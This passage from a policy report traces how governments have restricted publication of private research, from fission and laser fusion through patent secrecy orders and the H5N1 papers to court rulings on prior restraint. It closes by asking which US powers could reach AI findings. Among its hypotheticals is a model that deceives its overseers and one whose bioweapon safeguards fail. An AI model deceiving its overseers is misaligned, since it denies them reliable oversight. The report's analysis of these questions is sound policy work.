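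But the Germans did not need the Americans to find the error. According to the historian Mark Walker, another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, told German Army Ordnance about the problem of impurities, but it chose heavy water anyway because sufficiently pure graphite looked too expensive. Germany also controlled the Norwegian plant that made heavy water. If Walker is right, publication would have changed the German calculation only by making graphite seem more worth the money. Any effect would then have had to survive the 1942 decision not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. Secrecy about graphite plausibly slowed the German project, but the claim that it kept Hitler from getting a bomb depends on several further steps for which the evidence is poor.

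The rest of the record is mixed. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper suggesting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could also undergo fission. A few weeks later, the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper on neptunium that contained a clue to the same possibility, and the British embassy protested. In Germany that July, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a similar route to an explosive. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it.

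Quist thinks the secretive habits of two men, Lyman Briggs and Breit, probably also delayed the American bomb "for a significant time". Briggs, who chaired the uranium committee, failed to pass on a draft of the 1941 British report that found a bomb feasible, and Breit said little about the research he coordinated. Even when the scientists chose secrecy themselves, for a reason almost everyone now accepts, it kept useful results from colleagues as well as from the enemy.

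### Private work under nuclear law

After the war the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over, under a law that made nearly all nuclear information Restricted Data. Private parties usually complied when the Commission asked them to. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four did. The government first sued over privately produced Restricted Data in 1979, in a case about articles on the hydrogen bomb.

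From the mid-1960s the Commission's lawyers drafted a formal rule on what it called private Restricted Data. The New York City Bar Association responded that the Commission's legal authority rested on "fragile support" and that the rule would violate the right to free speech. Staff members suggested using contracts instead, in which companies would promise secrecy and the Commission would pay nothing. The Commission's general counsel objected that negotiation "seems an inappropriate method of governing", since a regulation would treat everyone alike. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the draft out for more legal advice, and it never took effect. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, a Michigan company came to the Commission later that year with the kind of research the rule was meant to cover.

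### KMS Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as the sun and the hydrogen bomb do. Keith Brueckner, a physicist in San Diego, went to a Soviet conference on fusion in 1968 at the Commission's request and came back interested in lasers. The Commission did not share his interest, according to Scienceline, an online science magazine. Brueckner then ran computer simulations of a laser beam striking a tiny sphere of hydrogen fuel. He expected the beam to heat the sphere, but in the simulation the surface boiled off and the recoil crushed the rest, which made fusion far easier.

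A hydrogen bomb also works by crushing fusion fuel, which Brueckner knew from consulting at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953. He told the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008) that Commission security officers informed him in 1969 that the work was classified and ordered him to stop. He and Keeve Siegel, the entrepreneur behind KMS Industries, took the matter to the commissioners, who let them continue.

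The permission was a no-cost contract, the device the general counsel had disliked. KMS could use its own money, build a laser, make fuel pellets and, if the Commission agreed, announce results in outline. It could not publish its designs, and Brueckner's papers suggest that it could hire only US citizens. An internal Commission letter of November 1970 (McCool 1970, in *Laser Classification Panel*) stated that the secrecy rules on laser fusion applied to "all citizens of the United States", whoever paid for their work.

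The Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification wrote that KMS seemed "content" with its contract by May 1971, in a memorandum reproduced in McCool (1971), in *Laser Classification Panel*. But Moshe Lubin, at the University of Rochester, had told the Commission that the rules curtailed the work he wanted to do. Gulf, an energy company that had thought of entering the field, no longer planned to invest its own money, though the memorandum does not give a reason. The director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, was willing to consider releasing more, and thought that declassification would probably encourage at least as much work in the United States as abroad. An outside panel then recommended "gradual declassification", according to the Commission's *Final Report of the Laser Classification Panel* (1971).

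This helped KMS less than one might expect. In September 1972 a team from Livermore published a paper in *Nature* on the idea of compressing fuel with lasers. Brueckner had no warning, and he was upset that government scientists had published things he had not been free to put in his own papers. The people who had kept his work secret were also his competitors, and they were better placed to get their own work released.

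Brueckner also had trouble with his patents. He applied for one on fuel pellets in July 1970 and received it in October 1981, a delay only partly due to secrecy. Wellerstein (2014), in the comments below the talk announcement *Public lecture*, says the Commission also disputed the invention's originality on the ground that Brueckner had used what he learned as a defence consultant. Wellerstein thinks Brueckner could not file abroad until the 1972 declassification. That mattered because European patents went to whoever filed first.

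Secrecy probably did not ruin the company, because no change in the secrecy rules would have made a small private reactor work in the 1970s. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 1978 that KMS had paid for all its fusion work privately until 1 May 1974, when it produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States. By then Brueckner knew that something was badly wrong with the theory. His calculations had implied that about a kilojoule of laser energy would ignite a pellet, and he later put the error at a factor of a thousand. In December 2022, Livermore first got more energy out of a pellet than its laser delivered, using a pulse of about two megajoules.

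Brueckner said in 2008 that the Commission had been reasonable and had delayed KMS by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that Brueckner's letters from the time read quite differently. After a long career of government consulting, Brueckner may have been generous in hindsight, so the delay he remembered is better treated as a minimum. Secrecy may also have cost outside investors money, which neither of them discussed. The government laboratories had expected much weaker results than KMS did, but investors could not examine the secret calculations behind either forecast. With more openness, the venture might have ended sooner.

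Laser fusion stayed partly secret for another two decades. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that researchers in Japan, Germany and elsewhere got a detailed look at Livermore's main experiments only after a decision in December 1993.

### SILEX

Natural uranium is mostly the isotope uranium-238, while reactors and bombs need a higher proportion of uranium-235. In 1992, an Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing a way to separate the two with lasers. The process, called SILEX, looked likely to be cheaper than using centrifuges. In 1996, USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it.

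Nuclear law allowed this because of an odd exception. Researchers may work openly on new ways to separate isotopes until a method shows a "reasonable potential" to produce useful quantities of bomb or reactor material, at which point it becomes secret. Quist jokes that such methods are classified in "adolescence" rather than at birth. A 1972 notice also told anyone developing such a method to inform the Commission when it worked.

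SILEX reached that stage in 2001. On 26 June the Energy Department announced in the Federal Register that the Secretary of Energy had classified "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. Under a 1998 rule, only the Secretary or the deputy could make such a decision, in writing and with public notice. This was the first time anyone had used the rule. An official called the procedure "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). The Australian government also classified the technology.

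The newsletter later described SILEX as the only case of its kind, but had to correct itself when Energy Department officials remembered KMS and at least one private laser process for enriching uranium besides SILEX. One official told Secrecy News of "a long history of us going out to people" in the private sector whose work might need classifying. Most of those approaches seem to have ended in an agreement that nobody announced, so public notices are an incomplete count of how often the government has done this.

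Silex and its partners could still develop, license and sell the process, but only through organisations that both governments approved, with secure sites and cleared staff. They could not publish the classified parts or show them to ordinary investors. USEC ended its support in 2002. A later American partner, Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), built a test facility and obtained a federal licence for a full-scale plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, despite objections from arms control groups including FAS, but did not build the plant. In April 2016 GE-Hitachi, GLE's main owner, announced that it wanted to reduce its stake, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*. That same year, GLE agreed to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the Energy Department as raw material for a possible plant in Kentucky, according to Silex's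 *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*.

Secrecy is probably not to blame for these delays. Demand for enriched uranium fell after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and established plants had spare capacity. Even without classification, the company would have kept most of the details as trade secrets. Classification may even have helped it by adding criminal penalties to the ordinary protection against leaks.

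The secrecy was also incomplete. In 2007, FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* said a Los Alamos paper described the process in "some fresh detail". The trade press has long reported the likely principle, which is tuning a laser to excite only the gas molecules containing uranium-235. Knowing this principle is far from enough to build a plant. No other country is publicly known to run a commercial plant of this type, though a government that had secretly copied the method for weapons would have no reason to announce it.

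### Inventors under secrecy orders

Unlike KMS and Silex, individual inventors often have no lawyers, no money and nothing the government wants. In April 2013 the journalist G. W. Schulz told the stories of three of them in *Government Secrecy Orders on Patents Keep Lid on Inventions*.

Robert Gold developed a form of wireless communication with less interference and better security. The Defense Department sponsored his research but let him share the patent rights so that he could sell the technology. In 2002 it obtained a secrecy order, because public knowledge of covert communication methods could weaken the military. Gold accepted that reasoning. The order stopped him from selling the technology for five years, until his attorney got it lifted. He had not managed to sell the idea, and he thought the market had moved on by then.

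James Constant, of California, applied in 1969 for a patent on a radar system for tracking shipping containers and parts on an assembly line. His secrecy order ended in 1971. He sued for damages, and when the case reached trial in 1982 the court ruled against him, saying his "lack of business experience" would have held him back anyway. Constant maintained that he'd had the only workable technology at the time. Schulz does not report why the government wanted the system kept secret.

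The third inventor, James Greer of Alabama, had an idea for detecting objects that might include stealth aircraft. He filed a patent application in 2000 and spent eight years under a secrecy order. The 2016 Bloomberg article on secret patents evidently describes the same man, though it spells his name Geer, and it identifies the agency as the Air Force. He was delighted at first, because he thought the order proved he had found something important and expected the government to pay him for it. His attorney, Steven Hoffberg, told Schulz that the application would have given an adversary no advantage after about 2004. He said that if the government would neither buy the product nor let them sell it, "we basically had no value".

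These accounts come from the inventors or their lawyers, and nobody can say whether the products would have sold. Most patented inventions earn little. Steven Aftergood, who tracked released inventions for the Federation of American Scientists, said in the same Financial Advisor article that most of them were "perfectly ordinary". That weakens both the idea that secrecy orders hide great discoveries and the case for the orders. One group of private inventors, from Michigan, did receive $63,000 from the government to settle a lawsuit that might have become a challenge to the Invention Secrecy Act itself.

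### The H5N1 papers

Biologists began to worry about publication after the anthrax letters of 2001. In August 2002 the American Society for Microbiology started screening papers sent to its journals for information that someone could misuse. The hardest test of that kind of review came in 2011.

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin wanted to know whether genetic changes could make it spread more easily. Each made a form that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier altered the bird virus directly and then passed it from ferret to ferret. The resulting virus had as few as five important mutations. Kawaoka combined a mutated H5 gene with genes from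 the pandemic flu of 2009. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects, and the government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this request. The request also fitted badly with NSDD-189, the 1985 presidential policy that makes classification the way to restrict federally funded basic research, because nobody had classified this work.

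Supporters of redaction argued that a laboratory accident or a deliberate release could start a pandemic, and that publishing the details would give more people the means to cause either. Those who wanted full publication replied that health agencies needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in poultry, and that flu specialists could work out much of the method from the conclusions. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work so that governments could discuss it.

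The plan depended on giving the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. In 1940 Breit could do this with a short mailing list. In 2012 the people who might need to know the mutations included public health laboratories in every country with infected birds, and officials could not find a workable way to choose among them. Export rules made sharing harder because they generally exempt openly published research but not withheld details. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

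In March the board reversed itself, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers and made clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May.

The Dutch government held that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal was an export under European rules against the spread of weapons, and that he needed a licence. He threatened to submit it without one, then applied under protest and received the licence within days, in late April. *Science* published the paper in June. His institution still challenged the licence requirement in court, and a Dutch court upheld it in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientific manuscript needs an export licence.

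The two papers came out about five or six months after the board's request. The pause delayed the field longer, lasting a year instead of the planned 60 days. The researchers chose to pause, though governments were watching closely and funded some of their laboratories. Nobody has shown that the published details helped anyone do harm, and it is equally difficult to show that they stopped an outbreak.

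### The cases side by side

| Case | Who decided | How long secrecy held | Whether rivals found the result anyway | What the researchers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's patent | Szilard, with the Admiralty's consent | 13 years for the patent; about three for the idea | Yes, soon after the discovery of fission | Little |
| Fission papers | The scientists, then Breit's committee | Mostly until after the war | Partly: Germans thought of a related route to a bomb, and Soviet physicists noticed the silence | Prompt credit; some useful exchange with colleagues |
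| KMS Fusion | The AEC, through a contract | About three years for the main idea; over 20 for some details | Yes: Livermore had worked on it earlier, in secret | The chance to publish first; an early patent |
| SILEX | The Secretary of Energy, with the owners' agreement | Since 2001, with partial disclosures | Not publicly known | Freedom to choose partners and publish |
| Gold, Constant and Greer | Defence agencies, through secrecy orders | Five years, up to two, and eight | Unknown | Time in the market; Constant also lost his lawsuit |
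| H5N1 papers | An advisory board, the journals and the Dutch government | About half a year | Yes: two teams reached similar results at almost the same time | Months of delay, and a year's pause in research |

Secrecy lasted longest for SILEX and the finer details of laser fusion, where a rival needs costly equipment and years of practice as well as the idea. Secrecy worked least well for ideas that followed quickly from something already public. A chain reaction was obvious once scientists had split uranium, and two flu laboratories had reached the same result before any official read their papers. The comparison is rough because a perfectly kept secret would not appear in the table.

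Whether researchers could keep working during the secrecy affected their losses more than how long it lasted. KMS and Silex could keep working under contract. The physicists on Breit's list could also keep working, and their papers would carry their original dates. Gold's five years of secrecy were shorter than SILEX's has been, but he couldn't talk to customers during that time.

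## What courts have said about banning publication

Most of the inventors and scientists in these histories complied, negotiated or waited. A few asked a court whether the government had the right to silence them, and even fewer got an answer. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, and American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are bans imposed before publication.

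Someone who faces only the threat of prosecution can publish and then challenge the law in court, but someone under a judge's order generally has to obey it until a court lifts it, even if the order turns out to be unconstitutional. While the order is in force, the public can't judge what it is missing. The presumption against bans does not stop the government from prosecuting people after they publish.

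### The Pentagon Papers test

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper. It allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

Forty years later the government tried to use that exception. In June 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* were publishing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, known as the Pentagon Papers, and the government asked the courts to stop them. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. Its joint opinion, a few paragraphs long, said the government had not met its "heavy burden".

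The test that later courts use comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which one other justice joined. Stewart believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the national interest, but he could not say that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Taken literally, this test protects nearly all research, because a scientific paper usually does harm only if someone reads it, builds something and then uses it, which can take years. But the Pentagon Papers were a history of past events, and no statute authorised the ban. The justices did not have to decide whether the government could ban publication of current technical information that Congress had told people to keep secret.

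### The hydrogen bomb article

A court faced that question in 1979. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, had asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and had never held a security clearance. Over six months, he visited weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission, interviewed employees, read public material and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors hoped that demystifying the weapons would help the case for disarmament.

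On 27 February the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data, nuclear information that US law treats as secret no matter who produces it. They offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine's lawyer said the magazine would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day.

Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin decided *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) from sworn written statements, without hearing the experts questioned. The statements contradicted each other. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, did not believe that scientists outside government weapons programmes knew the ideas in the article. Theodore Postol, who worked at a government laboratory, said that any competent physicist could derive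 them from an encyclopedia article.

Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the weapon sooner. Only five countries had it 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the ideas were harder to find than the magazine claimed. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Unlike in 1971, the government had a statute that banned disclosure and allowed it to ask for a court order.

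Warren made his decision by comparing the two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe press freedom, but a later court could correct that. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". On 26 March he banned the magazine from publishing the disputed parts until the case was over.

This reasoning falls short of the test Warren said he was applying. Stewart had asked whether publication would surely cause immediate damage. Warren found a "likelihood" of damage that depended on some country reading the article, building the weapon faster and perhaps using it. A judge who gives that much weight to the worst possible outcome can justify banning almost anything connected with weapons of mass destruction, however unlikely that outcome is.

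Warren was reluctant to issue the order and first offered to appoint five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media. He took the idea of an out-of-court settlement from the Federation of American Scientists, which urged the magazine to consider the damage the article could do. The group also warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The two sides did not agree to mediation, and the ban took effect the same day.

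That spring a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two government reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three ideas that the government called the essential secret. Warren issued a second opinion in June, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), refusing to lift the ban. He said that a mistaken release did not put a document in the public domain, and that he couldn't tell whether foreign agents had read it. He dismissed newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as speculation.

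Warren based the first point on *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, a 1975 ruling that classified information is public only once the government has officially disclosed it. The case concerned a book by two former officials who had signed secrecy agreements. Morland had signed no such agreement, and Warren did not explain why the rule should apply to him.

The lawsuit also helped to spread the secret. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's court statements had confirmed Morland's design was largely right, which nobody could have known from public sources. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote a letter describing his own design. The government got an order against one newspaper that planned to print the letter, but another, in Madison, Wisconsin, published it on 16 September.

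The government then dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it on 1 October in a one-word decision, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The Progressive ran the article as its November cover story, and the Justice Department later said it would not prosecute anyone.

Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later cases, as Parker (2009) says in the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, but only in the weak sense that other judges may cite it. None has to follow a temporary order by a single trial judge. No appeals court has decided whether the government can enforce the born-secret doctrine against someone who never had access to secrets. In practice, the case delayed the magazine's article by about six months.

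### Whether computer code is speech

The Justice Department's own lawyers concluded in 1978 that the arms export rules went too far in restricting cryptographers' papers. They objected that the rules gave officials no precise standard for refusing licences and did not guarantee authors a prompt hearing before a judge.

In the 1990s the same rules led to three lawsuits about software. Programmers write **source code**, which other programmers can read, and a computer translates it into **object code**, which it can run. The government argued that it was regulating what encryption programs did, not what their authors were saying. The authors replied that cryptographers explain ideas to each other in source code, much as mathematicians do with equations.

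| Case | Was source code speech? | What the courts did | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn v. Department of State* (Washington, 1996) | The judge assumed that it was | Upheld the rules | An appeals court sent the case back without ruling on speech |
| *Bernstein v. Department of State* (California, 1996–99) | Yes | A trial judge and an appeals panel found the licensing rules unconstitutional | The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion |
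| *Junger v. Daley* (Ohio, 1998–2000) | No at trial, yes on appeal | The trial judge upheld the rules, but the appeals court reversed the decision | The appeal ruling is binding in four states |

Philip Karn, an engineer, had asked to export the cryptography book and the disk. The judge held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the weapons list. He applied a lenient test to the free speech claim because he thought the government was concerned about foreigners using the code, not about the ideas it expressed.

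Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. Mark and Scher quote his complaint that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm", present it at conferences or post it online. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him by two votes to one. The panel objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought national security required it, that they had no firm deadline, and that the applicant could not ask a judge to review a refusal. The Justice Department had raised very similar objections in 1978.

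The appeals court withdrew that opinion less than five months later to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against what Bernstein was doing. The panel expressed no opinion on object code, although Mark and Scher say it denied that object code is speech. They also say the government withdrew the case, but it was the court that withdrew the ruling.

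Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The trial judge thought source code was mainly a device for making a computer do something. In April 2000 the appeals court disagreed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said the government could regulate code if it had a strong enough reason, and it sent the case back because the rules had changed.

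Calling code speech doesn't settle whether the government can ban it. In 2001 another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Free speech challenges to export controls have continued. In *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State* (2016), a law firm asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York to halt parts of the arms export rules, and the judge refused.

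An ordinary research paper probably has better protection than any of these programs. A paper can't be run on a computer, so it is harder for the government to argue that it is regulating something other than ideas.

### Inventors who asked for money

Inventors under secrecy orders have mostly sued for compensation, which the Invention Secrecy Act allows, rather than for the right to speak. Their first obstacle was getting a trial. Otto Halpern invented a way to hide objects from radar, and the patent office put his application under a secrecy order in May 1945. The order was still in force when he sued in 1956. The government argued that he could not sue until the order ended and that the court could not hold a closed trial. It also argued that it could in any case withhold the evidence as a state secret.

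In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that accepting them would make the right Congress had given inventors "completely illusory". The trial judge could hold the trial behind closed doors if that was safe. If the court had trouble finding a stenographer with a clearance, it could use those who already typed the Navy's letters about the invention.

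Eugene Clift had less success with the same court. His cipher device was under a secrecy order for only seven months, but he believed the government was using it and asked to see the contracts for official code machines. Admiral Inman of the NSA swore that those contracts were secret. In *Clift v. United States* (1979), the judges let the government withhold them, partly because Clift no longer had a clearance and could not have seen the evidence even in a closed court. But they revived his lawsuit, which the trial judge had dismissed, and suggested that he wait until the machines were obsolete.

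Inventors who did get a hearing usually failed to prove that secrecy had caused them a loss. In 1980, the Court of Claims held that James Constant could sue even though the secrecy order had not delayed his patent. He lost two years later because he had only his own word that customers had been interested. The court also noted that he had never asked the patent office for permission to tell them about the invention. Wheeler reviewed several such cases when he rejected James Linick's claim in 2012. One was *Weiss v. United States* (2001), in which the judge remarked that the inventor had shown evidence of "a bright idea" but not of "a valuable idea".

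Large companies can have the same problem. A Honeywell inventor applied in 1985 for a patent on night vision goggles that worked with colour displays, and the Navy had the application kept secret until 2000. When the patent office rejected a related 2002 application, Honeywell blamed the delay. According to Courthouse News, the company lost because the 2002 application was not based on the 1985 one, so Honeywell could not show that secrecy had caused the rejection.

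Alton Hornback sought compensation from the government for more than twenty years. The Air Force obtained a secrecy order on his missile guidance system in August 1987 and denied his claim the next year, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (1994). Hornback argued that the government had taken his property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. In *Alton B. Hornback v. United States*, the courts ruled that the Act's compensation procedure was his only remedy, and that he had not produced enough evidence of loss to use it. His last appeal, *Hornback v. United States* (2010), failed because the Act does not cover the government's use of an invention after the patent is issued.

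The Farrand Optical Company did better, at least at first. It had developed gun sights for the Air Force and, at the government's request, gave its engineering information to a second manufacturer, which then sold copies to the Air Force. Farrand won a judgment of more than $650,000. Dignan reported that an appeals panel reversed it in 1962 because the company had sued in the wrong court. The full court later split evenly on that question, which let the suit stay in the court where Farrand had filed it. Farrand could show actual sales of its invention, but most inventors under secrecy orders cannot.

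### The missing ruling on the Invention Secrecy Act

None of these cases decided whether the government may forbid a private inventor to talk about an invention. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, the Michigan inventors who eventually received $63,000, raised that question in May 2014. They argued that the secrecy orders the Air Force had obtained violated the First Amendment by stopping them from speaking to customers, and the Fifth Amendment by taking their property without a fair procedure or fair payment.

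In *Damnjanovic v. U.S. Dept. of Air Force* (2015), a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed the couple's free speech claim because they lacked standing, which requires a continuing injury that a ruling could fix. The orders had already been lifted. Their claim for compensation went ahead, and the government settled it that December. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2016 that no constitutional challenge had "dislodged or modified the Act". No court is known to have ruled since then on whether the Act violates the First Amendment.

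Both sides would have serious arguments. The government could argue that the inventor chose to apply for a patent, a benefit to which Congress attached secrecy and compensation as conditions. But a secrecy order still silences an inventor who gives up the application, and no judge approves the order beforehand. The Act's "detrimental" test is also far easier to meet than Stewart's test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

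In the 2016 Bloomberg article reprinted in The Indiana Lawyer, the historian Alex Wellerstein called the government's legal basis for keeping private information secret "very vulnerable". He thinks the government settles cases like this one to avoid a precedent. The timing only partly fits that theory, because the settlement ruled out an appeal but came after the judge had dismissed the constitutional claim. Lifting the orders had done more to protect the Act, but nobody outside the Air Force knows whether that was why they were lifted.

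The government has backed down before a final ruling in several disputes. It ended the orders on Davida, Nicolai and Shamir within months or days, dropped the *Progressive* case once the secret was out, and relaxed the encryption rules before the Bernstein rehearing. It had other reasons each time, so this does not prove that officials expected to lose. Still, the government's weakest cases are the least likely to produce a judgment. The Act's survival since 1952 is therefore poor evidence that it is constitutional.

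### People who have signed secrecy agreements

The law is much clearer, and much less protective, for people who have promised to keep secrets. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), published a memoir about the fall of Saigon without first showing it to the agency, though he had agreed to do so when he joined. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court still awarded the government all his profits from the book and upheld an order that he submit his future writing for review. The majority reasoned that a former officer could easily misjudge what was harmless, and that the agency needed the chance to check.

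The heavy presumption against prior restraint hardly applies to someone in Snepp's position. In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former intelligence and military employees argued that the review system violated their right to free speech. The trial court and the appeals court both relied on *Snepp* in ruling against them, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances.

The duty to submit a manuscript is broader than the power to censor it. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), an appeals court held that the CIA could make a former officer remove only classified information that the government had not already disclosed. But reviewers can disagree about which information qualifies. The Army Reserve cleared Anthony Shaffer's book about Afghanistan, but after the publisher printed it, three other agencies demanded hundreds of cuts, according to the U.S. District Court for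 the District of Columbia's *Shaffer v. Defense Intelligence Agency et al* (2015). In July 2025, another veteran sued the Defense Department over limits on a manuscript that he says is unclassified, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Macmasters v. Department of Defense*.

Employees of private companies sign similar agreements when they get a clearance for government work. The wording determines what they must submit, but an agreement does not normally give the government control over research unrelated to the secrets they have seen. It is difficult to prove that the research is unrelated. Keith Brueckner faced this problem when officials claimed that his fusion patents drew on what he had learned as a weapons consultant.

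Morland and the editors of *The Progressive* refused security clearances in 1979 because the agreements that came with them would have restricted what they could publish, so they could not attend the closed hearings in their own case. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended, but were not allowed to tell their clients what they had heard.

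## Which existing powers could reach an AI finding

An American AI researcher who has never held a clearance or a government contract is in much the same position as Howard Morland was in 1979, except that Congress had made Morland's subject secret by law and has passed no such law for AI. Officials who wanted to suppress an AI result would therefore have to use a power written for something else.

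How well that power fitted would depend on the result. Consider four:

- **Safeguard failure:** a tester finds that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons don't work.
- **Deception result:** an evaluator finds that a model deceives the people overseeing it.
- **Training method:** a developer finds a way to train equally good models with much less computing power.
- **Cipher weakness:** a model finds a mathematical flaw in a widely used cipher.

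The safeguard failure and the deception result are safety findings, and the training method is a capability finding. The cipher weakness has elements of both. The table applies to a researcher who worked in the United States with private money and has no agreement with the government.

| Power | Safeguard failure | Deception result | Training method | Cipher weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | No: nobody can patent a test result, though a patent application for the repair could draw an order | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the developer applies for a patent | Only through an application for a device or method that uses it |
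| Executive Order 13526 | No: the government neither owns nor controls the result | No, and it may also count as basic research | No: the government neither owns nor controls it | No, though the NSA could classify its own discovery of the same flaw |
| Restricted Data | No, but a nuclear version might be | No | No | No |
| Export controls | Not after publication; before that, the dangerous biological details may need a licence | Unlikely at any stage | Not after publication; before that, mainly limits on embargoed countries and weapons uses | Not after publication; before that, possibly, as codebreaking technology |
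| Contract, clearance or testing agreement | Only if the researcher accepts one | Only if the researcher accepts one | Only if the developer accepts one | Only if the researcher accepts one |

### Most findings are not inventions

A secrecy order requires a patent application, and nobody can patent the fact that a safeguard fails or that a model produces deceptive output. American courts also refuse patents on mathematics as such, so the cipher weakness itself cannot be patented. Someone could still apply for a patent on a machine that exploits the weakness or on a repaired cipher.

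The training method is a better target, because AI developers do patent methods. Google holds American patents on dropout, a common way to stop a network from memorising its training data, and on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. It filed its first transformer application in May 2017 and put the research paper online about three weeks later. To keep the transformer secret, screeners would have had to notice the application, refer it and have a secrecy order issued within those three weeks.

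A secrecy order could reach a safety finding indirectly, through a patent application. If a company whose safeguard failed applied to patent the repair, the application might also have to describe the attack. An order would then stop the company from sharing unpublished details of either one with other developers. The USPTO would also withhold any international application the company had filed from the international patent bureau for as long as the order lasted. The order would not bind an outside tester who had found the same failure.

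### Who owns the result

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lists eight subjects that officials may classify, including cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Officials could probably fit all four findings into the list. The deception result would be the hardest to fit, unless the armed forces or a power company were using the model.

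The main obstacle is the order's condition that the government must own, produce, commission or control the information. An agency that tests a model on its own computers owns the result, but it has no claim to the result when a company tests its own model with its own staff. The order does not define "control", so the cases in between are open to argument.

If a company sends its test report to an agency, the agency can restrict its own copy, but receiving a copy probably doesn't give it control over what the company already knew. The order's definition of government records supports this reading, because it includes records held by contractors and grantees only where the contract or grant gives the agency control. The agency would have a much stronger claim if it had paid for the test or supplied secret questions for it.

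Contractors and grantees who produce something they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A university group with a federal grant could therefore have its results classified, though this duty applies only if the researchers believe the results need classification.

Even when the government owns a result, the Obama administration's order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. The case for this protection is strongest for the deception result, at least if it comes from a general study of how models behave. The cipher weakness may be the purest science of the four, but a way to read other people's messages clearly relates to national security. Testing a safeguard and cutting the cost of training are closer to engineering than to basic research.

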